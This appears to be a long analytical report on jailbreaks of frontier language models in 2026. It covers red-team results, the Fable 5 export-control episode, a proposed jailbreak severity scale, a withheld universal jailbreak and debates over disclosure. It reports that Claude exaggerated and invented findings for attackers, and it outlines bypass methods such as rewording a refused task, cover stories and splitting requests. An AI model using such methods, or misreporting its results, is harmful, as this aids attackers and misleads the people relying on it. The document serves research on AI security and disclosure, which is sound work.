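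| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

An "attempt" means something different in each row. One attempt at repeated rewriting could involve up to 96 prompts (12 rounds in each of eight parallel conversations), while an attempt at persuasion used only one. With fixed disguises, each request counted as six attempts, one for each disguise. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were therefore 0.17% of attempts, but they could have unblocked up to 80 of the 7,826 requests, or about 1%.

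The rewriting tests also covered only some categories, with a different set for each model. Franco calls Fable 5's 4.70% a lower bound, but this is true only of the number of successes. Testing every category could have raised or lowered the rate.

The results help to explain why 0DIN's count fell so sharply. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the success rate fell by 79% for fixed disguises and 86% for persuasion, close to the 88% fall in 0DIN's count, but by only 41% for tree search. Fable 5 was much better at resisting attacks that don't adapt, which make up most of a catalogue, but it improved less against attackers who learned from each reply. Groups of agents like Pliny's are best suited to such adaptive attacks.

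### The effect of the classifiers

Fable 5 returned text in only 56.1% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search came mainly from declining more often, and that it was not much harder to break once it answered.

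That conclusion is a little unfair to Fable 5. A blocked request gives an attacker nothing, so blocking it is a success for the defence. Leaving out the blocked requests also makes the comparison uneven, because the requests Fable 5 answered may differ from those Opus 4.8 answered.

The study does not establish why so many responses were empty. Franco says production safeguards such as output filters were not part of the test, but the attacks reached the models through a hosted service, and Anthropic's API blocks requests that trigger Fable 5's classifiers. The classifiers may therefore have caused some of the empty responses.

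The results by subject fit this explanation. In cybersecurity, which the classifiers cover, tree search and persuasion together succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.28% against Fable 5. On misinformation, which Anthropic does not list among the classifiers' subjects, the attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time against Fable 5, the highest rate of the three models. This supports Anthropic's distinction between the classifiers and the model's own refusals, although better training on cybersecurity could have produced the same pattern.

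The cybersecurity figures also show a weakness in the fallback system. When a classifier sends a request to Opus 4.8, the model answering is less capable at hacking than Fable 5 but easier to jailbreak. If some of Pliny's answers came from Opus 4.8, Anthropic was right that they did not show what Fable 5 would do, but they may still have been answers that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

### How the judges changed the results

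The first version of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used three judges and required two to agree. It reported success rates of 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5 under the strongest attacks, compared with 8.5% and 5.0% in the revised version. One of the original judges approved at least 99% of the answers it received, so approval from either of the other two was nearly always enough.

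The new judges still disagreed a lot. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the answers they reviewed as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% as harmful. The table shows how the combined results for tree search and persuasion change with the number of judges that must agree.

| Judges required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
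| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most resistant model under every rule. The order of the other two depends on how strict the rule is. All the rates may be too low, because the judges reviewed only answers that another AI model had already flagged, and nobody has checked a large sample by hand.

### Why Fable 5.1 did worse

Fable 5.1 was newer than Fable 5 but much more vulnerable to persuasion. A single reworded request succeeded 7.63% of the time, about 18 times as often as against Fable 5. On requests about psychological manipulation, tree search and persuasion together succeeded 45.6% of the time. On child-safety requests, however, tree search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (5.49%) than against Fable 5 (10.17%).

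The comparison is flawed because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have improved all the attacks by about the same amount, and should not have made Fable 5.1 safer on any subject. The first claim is doubtful because persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker words one message, so a better attacker might improve persuasion more than it improves tree search, which can recover from a bad start. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference it caused, but Franco has not done this.

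### Do fixed disguises still work?

The fixed disguises in Franco's study overlap with several of the techniques attributed to Pliny, including altered characters, split requests and fictional framing. They succeeded in only 17 of 46,956 attempts against Fable 5, so it is unlikely that any one of them, used unchanged, explains Pliny's results. The low success rate is much weaker evidence about what agents could do by combining the techniques and adjusting them after each refusal.

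*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), published by a consortium that develops AI tests, found that role-play and other templates were among the most effective attacks on average across the systems it tested. Franco tested fixed disguises on only two models, both from a company that had been training against role-play prompts since at least 2023, so the result does not show that fixed templates have stopped working on AI systems in general.

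## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and the severity scale that followed

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, because the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. The public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. Anthropic attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find flaws in software. Some accounts, including Hall's, attribute it to Pliny's jailbreak instead.

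The evidence suggests that the jailbreak came from Amazon rather than Pliny. Officials told reporters about Amazon's report, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (Fortune, 2026). That description fits Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, much better than Pliny.

### From the order to the model's return

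Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. According to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic left them up, and the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

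The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, whether inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It did not forbid Americans to use them, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

On 26 June the department let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

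### What the government has said

The order came as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules he cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Lutnick did not explain which military uses the models made possible, or why a rule about those countries should apply to every foreign national. The essay also argues that letting somebody chat with a model may not count as exporting it, because the user never receives the weights.

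Officials publicly discussed Anthropic's behaviour as much as the danger. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. By both accounts, Anthropic did not take the model down when officials asked, but the two sides disagree about whether it knew enough by then to fix the jailbreak.

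S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a congressional hearing that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

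Officials were no clearer about why they lifted the order. Lutnick's reference to the risks "now presented" by the models suggests that something had changed, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things.

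### How serious was the finding?

Amazon's report is not public. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert on a Commerce Department advisory committee, who read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5 to review the code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it did. They turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several manual steps.

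The researchers described nearly the same task in different words, and the safeguards treated it differently. The technique used no cipher, persona or foreign language.

Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She says no company could remove the ability without making its model worse at repairing software. But Fable 5 had refused to look for the flaws when the researchers asked directly, so the new wording did get past a safeguard, though her point that the safeguard protected very little is stronger.

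Anthropic's tests support her on this. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, made the finding sound milder than it was, because it mentions only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and not the exploit code.

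The administration feared something much worse. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. An official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none had reached Mythos's level.

Nothing that Moussouris or Anthropic describes comes close to the full abilities of Mythos 5. But Anthropic's comparison doesn't entirely answer the government's concern. It shows that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's examples, which were already known or deliberately planted. An attacker could ask Fable 5 to fix other code. To find out whether the technique was dangerous, someone would have to test whether it lets Fable 5 find flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but does not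 describe such a test.

Many security professionals sided with Moussouris. CyberScoop reports that dozens signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable", and that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the order was really about national security. The letter shows how much the signatories valued the model for defence, but it is weak evidence about the finding because, as Moussouris acknowledges, her colleagues had not read the report.

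### The new classifier

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one technique and does not show how well the classifier handles new wordings. CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI verified the 99%, but Anthropic's announcement does not say so.

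The fallback to Opus 4.8 also limits what the classifier achieves. Opus was one of the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so someone who triggers the classifier may still get those flaws from Opus. The classifier makes a real difference only for flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus can't.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it has not published a rate. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions affected predates the change. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that she predicted this result. She argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and must therefore defend themselves with a weaker model while attackers use foreign and open-weight ones.

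Some of her evidence is about other safeguards, such as a question about bee flatulence that set off the biological weapons filter, not the new cybersecurity classifier. Resilient Cyber gives a closer example. Its author was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when a classifier switched him to Opus 4.8. A few anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, and without a figure from Anthropic, outsiders can't weigh the new classifier's drawbacks against its benefits.

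### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

Many of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through.

In July Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. Many items on the list are "dual use", meaning that both attackers and defenders need them.

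| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems to test them, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
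| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow it, with some false alarms |

The safety margin separates minor jailbreaks from harmful ones. Minor jailbreaks get only answers such as help in finding an easy flaw. Anthropic divides harmful jailbreaks into narrow and universal. A prompt that gets Fable 5 to write a particular piece of ransomware but fails on every other forbidden task would be a narrow harmful jailbreak. If it also produced spyware, exploits and an attack on a power station, it would be universal.

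The number of minor jailbreaks depends partly on how large a margin the company sets. If the model answers a request to find an easy flaw, the answer counts as a jailbreak only when the margin is large enough that the model was supposed to refuse. Fable 5 could therefore have more reported jailbreaks than an older model because it is stricter.

On 30 June Anthropic wrote that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far seemed minor. The exploit code in Amazon's report is a difficult case because Anthropic's own list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, which the classifiers should block. If the code only confirmed that a repair worked, as Moussouris's account suggests, "minor" is reasonable. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak, which sometimes took the model through several steps of an attack, is harder to call minor.

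### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble in June on the lack of a common way to rate jailbreaks. Developers had no agreed standard for deciding which reports were urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. Software security has long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In early July Anthropic published a draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

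The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts | Existing tools can already do the same |
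| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works at once, with little skill in prompting | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

Anthropic calls uplift "capability gain". It is lower if the model produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the ones that work, because the attacker then still needs that expertise. Hacking skill and prompting skill count separately, so a jailbreak could be very hard to carry out but give expert-level help once it works.

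The assessor then adds the scores:

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise, the total determines a provisional level, which assessors may raise but never lower. They might raise it because the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or because combining it with another jailbreak makes it more dangerous.

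### Log4Shell and Amazon's report on the scale

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can, so the capability gain is high. If the technique works only on that flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. But Log4Shell was a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, so the assessors would have good reason to raise the level.

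The same answer today would have a capability gain of zero, which would make the jailbreak CJS-0. By the same rule, the finding that took Fable 5 offline would probably be CJS-0, because weaker models could have found every flaw and produced every exploit in Amazon's examples. An assessor who shared the government's fears might object that capability gain should reflect what the technique could do with harder code. Assessors cannot use the scale to settle that disagreement without the missing test.

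When severity is measured against other available models, one company's release of a capable model with weak safeguards means that jailbreaks of every other company's models receive lower severity ratings. That is correct for a single jailbreak, since an attacker could use the weakly protected model instead. But each company could then point to the others as a reason not to fix its own weaknesses.

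### GODMODE GPT as a test case

Applying the scale to GODMODE GPT is only an exercise, because Anthropic designed the scale for cybersecurity and GODMODE GPT's best-known answers concerned drugs and napalm. Three of the axes are still easy to score. Anybody could open GODMODE GPT on OpenAI's website, so its discoverability was as high as possible. Weaponization was easy because using it took no skill in prompting. Its breadth was probably high because it answered questions on several unrelated subjects, though the news reports do not show how many kinds of cyberattack it would help with.

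The rating then depends on capability gain, which was probably low if, as BGR thought, similar information was already online. GODMODE GPT was CJS-0 if it added nothing to what was already available in May 2024, but if it added even a little, the three high scores would count in full.

Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. The table compares GODMODE GPT, which scores 1 on capability gain, with a hypothetical secret technique that gives experts powerful help with one kind of attack.

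| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GODMODE GPT | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Secret expert technique | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

GODMODE GPT scores more than twice as high as the secret technique, although many people would worry more about the technique. Assessors could raise the secret technique's level but could not lower GODMODE GPT's, even though OpenAI removed GODMODE GPT within hours. A small change from 0 to 1 on the axis that is hardest to measure would move GODMODE GPT from the bottom of the scale to near the top.

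*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a similar example from Anthropic, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic rates this prompt CJS-4. That rating makes sense for a model that could do serious hacking, but GPT-4o was far less capable, and today its help would almost certainly count as no gain.

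### Criticism of the scale and its adoption

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls the four axes a reasonable start but says they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous on an AI agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot. The newsletter cites the history of CVSS, which many organisations used to decide what to fix first, even though it does not measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS.

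His other main objection is that the companies drafting the scale also make the models it will rate. He would prefer an independent body to run the scale and suggests OWASP, a software security organisation already developing a broader scoring system for weaknesses in AI. He acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project, which gives him an interest in its success. Anthropic also has a representative among the founders, which makes it odder that the company started a separate scale.

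It matters who scores a jailbreak because outside testers and developers often disagree about severity. Drawing on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release, Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A shared scale would at least focus these disputes on particular scores, but a company could still give a jailbreak of its own model a low score for capability gain.

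No other developer seems to have publicly adopted the scale since July, even though three of the largest technology companies were helping to draft it. The scale also does not bind the government. Kessler told the hearing that companies now know his bureau can limit the spread of models if they do not follow the process in the president's June 2026 executive order. Under that officially voluntary process, developers give officials access to a model before its release.

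In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, the company had argued that if withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak became the standard across the industry, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The November pause is voluntary and applies only to Anthropic's new models, but it means the company no longer considers its current filters good enough for the next general release.

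## The universal jailbreak withheld in July 2026 and the argument over disclosure

On 24 July 2026 Pliny claimed to have found a jailbreak technique that worked on every model they tested. Pliny usually publishes new methods quickly but kept this one secret, saying they feared it would lead to more model bans. At the time, Claude Fable 5 had been back online for just over three weeks.

No developer or outside tester appears to have confirmed the claim. Pliny does not seem to have published the technique since, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has fixed it. It is also unclear how many models "every model" covers, or whether "worked" means one bad answer from each or hundreds.

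The fear was reasonable, because in June the US government had in effect taken Fable 5 off the market over one reported bypass, and some people blamed Pliny. A method that worked on every company's models could give officials a reason to act against several companies at once. Secrecy also makes the claim impossible to rebut, because nobody can examine answers that Pliny has not released. In June, Anthropic could examine Pliny's screenshots and tell SecurityWeek why they did not show a true jailbreak.

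### Could one technique work on every model?

Five days after Pliny's claim, the non-profit FAR.AI published a test of four leading models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. They then estimated what an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find one.

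| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | $24 for cyberattacks, $58 for every domain tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't refute Pliny, because FAR.AI tested combinations of known techniques, left out some attacks, and based its prices on a low-effort attacker. On some models, involving an expert increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

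Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute had already found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before releasing the model. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes a 100% success rate against frontier models, although better safeguards had made jailbreaking them much harder.

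A skilled jailbreaker could therefore plausibly break every model. Breaking them all with one technique is a stronger claim, and the closest documented case falls short of it. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a universal jailbreak that a safety researcher found by accident in September 2025. While generating fake records of misbehaving AI agents to train systems that detect such behaviour, the researcher noticed that the prompt could be adapted to make a model answer almost any harmful question. The researcher got it working reliably on one model in two or three hours, and within about three days had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of the four frontier models of the time.

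The researcher later tried the prompt on 23 models, with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An answer counted only if an AI judge gave it a perfect score on Souly and colleagues' scale. These are some of the results, with and without the step in which a model reasons before it answers:

| Share of requests that succeeded | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
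| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | about 20% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The prompt that had jailbroken most leading models in 2025 failed completely against several newer ones. If Pliny's technique worked on all the strongest models of July 2026, it was a much greater achievement than the 2025 prompt.

However, a model's resistance to one technique is weak evidence that it will resist others. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored 0% on this test, apparently without help from a separate classifier, but it did badly on the Yoruba requests in *TukaBench*.

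### What outsiders contribute

Outsiders find attacks that a company would be unlikely to plan for. The LessWrong researcher was not trying to jailbreak anything, and every technique in the prompt had already appeared in published research. When the researcher removed the prompt's six components one at a time, one that had seemed important had no effect, while another was essential on several models.

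A developer could automatically test combinations of known techniques, as FAR.AI did, but there are a great many to test. Twenty techniques form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, before any changes in wording. People who experiment for fun can help narrow the search by noticing which combinations look promising.

Outsiders can also compare rival companies' products under the same conditions. FAR.AI points out that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which shows improvement but not whether the safeguards are good. For example, SpaceXAI's Grok 4 was among the easiest models to break with the LessWrong prompt in late 2025. In the later test, Grok 4.5 gave only one partly harmful answer to that prompt. By that measure SpaceXAI had made great progress, but FAR.AI could still break Grok 4.5 for $58. SpaceXAI may have blocked one kind of prompt and left many others.

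Public failures can also push a company to be more open. In July Anthropic started a programme that lets anyone report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper attribute this to pressure from the June shutdown. They note that Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons, where the danger is at least as great, is still closed and confidential.

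Not all of these benefits require publishing a working prompt. FAR.AI published prices and success rates. The LessWrong researcher published test results and a general description, and offered a private report to AI companies and government institutes. Both gave readers much more to assess than Pliny did in July.

Publishing the prompt lets anyone check the claim, but it also gives a ready-made method to people who could not have written one. FAR.AI took parts of its successful attacks from public forums and code collections, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes. But withholding the prompt protects people only until someone else has the same idea. The LessWrong researcher and Pliny independently found that presenting harmful text as made-up data could get past safeguards, and Pliny published a prompt of this kind for GPT-5.2.

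A successful jailbreak can also look more dangerous than it is. The judge in the LessWrong test rated how specific and convincing an answer was, not whether it was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests without any jailbreak, in most cases describing the information as public knowledge.

### Evidence of real misuse

People have certainly used jailbroken chatbots to attack others. It is much less clear whether they used prompts that hobbyists had published.

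Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for weaknesses, write exploits, collect passwords and sort stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

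The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Jailbreakers commonly use role-play and split up requests, but Anthropic does not mention the attackers using a published prompt. They probably did not need one, because they had built their own system for controlling many copies of Claude.

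Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down, but some break-ins still succeeded.

A second case involved Spanish prompts. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) cites the Israeli company Gambit Security, which said an unknown person began using Claude against Mexican government networks in December 2025. Gambit said the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives Gambit's later account, in which a small group breached nine agencies over two and a half months.

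The hacker claimed to be working for a bug bounty. Claude questioned the claim when the instructions included deleting logs, replying that people doing legitimate bounty work need to document their actions, not hide them. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan to follow. This worked, although Claude still refused some later requests.

The hacker seems to have got past the safeguards by switching from conversation to a detailed plan, and probably not by using Spanish. The targets were Mexican, so a hacker might well write in Spanish anyway, and Claude had recognised the danger when addressed in Spanish. Ford and colleagues also found almost identical attack success rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in US English and Mexican Spanish. Claims Journal does not connect the detailed plan with any public jailbreak.

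Parts of Gambit's account are disputed. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no recent breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems. Gambit said the hacker had also obtained help from ChatGPT, while OpenAI said its tools had refused. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the same day as its findings, which gave it a reason to want attention. But Anthropic investigated, confirmed that the hacker had jailbroken Claude, and banned the accounts.

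Shared methods clearly mattered in a third case. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described foreign jihadists visiting camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak chatbots. About 30 to 50 people attended one session. Trained members asked the trainers for help when a chatbot refused, and switched accounts if a company blocked one.

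Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-planned attacks, but Juelich did not measure how much AI had helped or test the methods against the latest safeguards. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Islamic State has offered jailbreak training since 2023, when DAN and similar prompts were easy to find. The trainers may have learned from public prompts, but neither article traces the methods to their source.

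None of these accounts shows that a prompt published by Pliny or another hobbyist led to an attack, but this is only weak evidence that public prompts are harmless. Investigators rarely say where an attacker got a prompt, and developers can train classifiers to recognise famous ones, so the attackers who succeed may be those who have changed the wording. The cases suggest that organised attackers depend less on one clever prompt than on persistence, a plausible cover story and plenty of accounts. Withholding a prompt does little to stop such groups, but it probably does more to stop people with less time and skill.

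### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Security researchers have argued for decades about publishing the flaws they find. Their usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately, gives it a few months to repair the flaw, and then publishes. The deadline discourages the company from ignoring the report. Publishing after the repair helps other programmers avoid the same mistake and shows customers why they need to install the update.

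Coordination is harder when several companies have the same flaw, because a company that publishes early exposes the others. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares a set of flaws disclosed in October 2026 with the one Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system. She expects many more such cases as people use AI to examine widely shared code. A jailbreak that works on every company's models poses the same coordination problem.

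Publishing an attack after it has been fixed makes less sense for jailbreaks than for software bugs, because the fix is often incomplete. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and check that the exploit no longer works, but a developer that trains a classifier on a reported jailbreak may block that prompt and miss a variant, as Shen and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 in 2023. In the UK institute's more recent tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI fixed the attacks the testers reported, but the testers found universal jailbreaks in every round. Publishing an old attack could therefore help someone develop a new one.

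Fixing one model also doesn't protect others. In the LessWrong test, every DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to nearly all the requests. People who have downloaded such a model can keep using it even if the company releases a safer version. Models that run only on a company's own servers are easier to fix than most software, because the company can add a classifier for everyone at once.

Developers disagree about how hard the repairs are. According to Gleave, Google argues that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and are therefore unsuitable for a disclosure programme. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They may be right, but blocking one class doesn't make a model secure. Hall notes that Anthropic, which has invested heavily in such defences, suspects that no company can currently achieve perfect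 resistance.

Some software flaws cannot be repaired either. In June 2026 the security company Paradigm Shift published an exploit for a flaw in the permanent start-up code of some older Apple chips. Apple cannot change that code on devices it has already sold. In *Introducing usbliter8* (2026), Paradigm Shift says it published the exploit to document the danger and improve understanding of this kind of security, and advises users to move to newer hardware. A judge later ordered the exploit taken offline, but Chawake's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (2026) reports that the lawsuit was about trade secrets.

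The iPhone case is a poor precedent for publishing jailbreaks because people with an affected phone can protect themselves by replacing it. With a jailbreak, the attacker chooses the vulnerable model and uses it against somebody else. A Mexican taxpayer could not have protected their records by choosing a different chatbot. Anthropic argues that publishing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers because defenders learn what to fix. Only the model's developer can fix most jailbreaks, so the full prompt is much more useful to the developer than to the public.

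The public still has good reason to know that a jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how long the developer took to respond. A researcher can publish all of that without the prompt. Withholding the technique was defensible, but the strongest criticism of how Pliny handled the July claim is that an independent tester could have checked it in private and published the results.

### Where outsiders can report a jailbreak

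Reporting a jailbreak privately is harder than it sounds. This was the position in August 2026, mostly as Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe it:

| Channel | Who can report | Payment | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and other weapons of mass destruction (HackerOne) | Accepted applicants | Bounty | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 (HackerOne) | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
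| OpenAI, biology and related weapons | Accepted applicants | Bounty | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | No dedicated programme for jailbreaks | None | No agreed terms |

Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in an earlier bounty. 0DIN's rewards depend on severity and impact, and a finder can earn them without joining a developer's own programme.

OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's weapons programme also forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, even after they have been fixed. Some secrecy is sensible, because a prompt that produces instructions for a biological weapon should not be public. But these terms also stop a researcher from revealing that a company took six months to respond, and they do not clearly permit the researcher to warn a rival company whose model has the same weakness.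 Anthropic's cybersecurity programme explicitly allows such warnings, so less strict terms are workable.

Some capable people refuse to take part. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, a commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that the subject interested them but that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". Pliny had objected to the secrecy of Anthropic's 2025 challenge for similar reasons.

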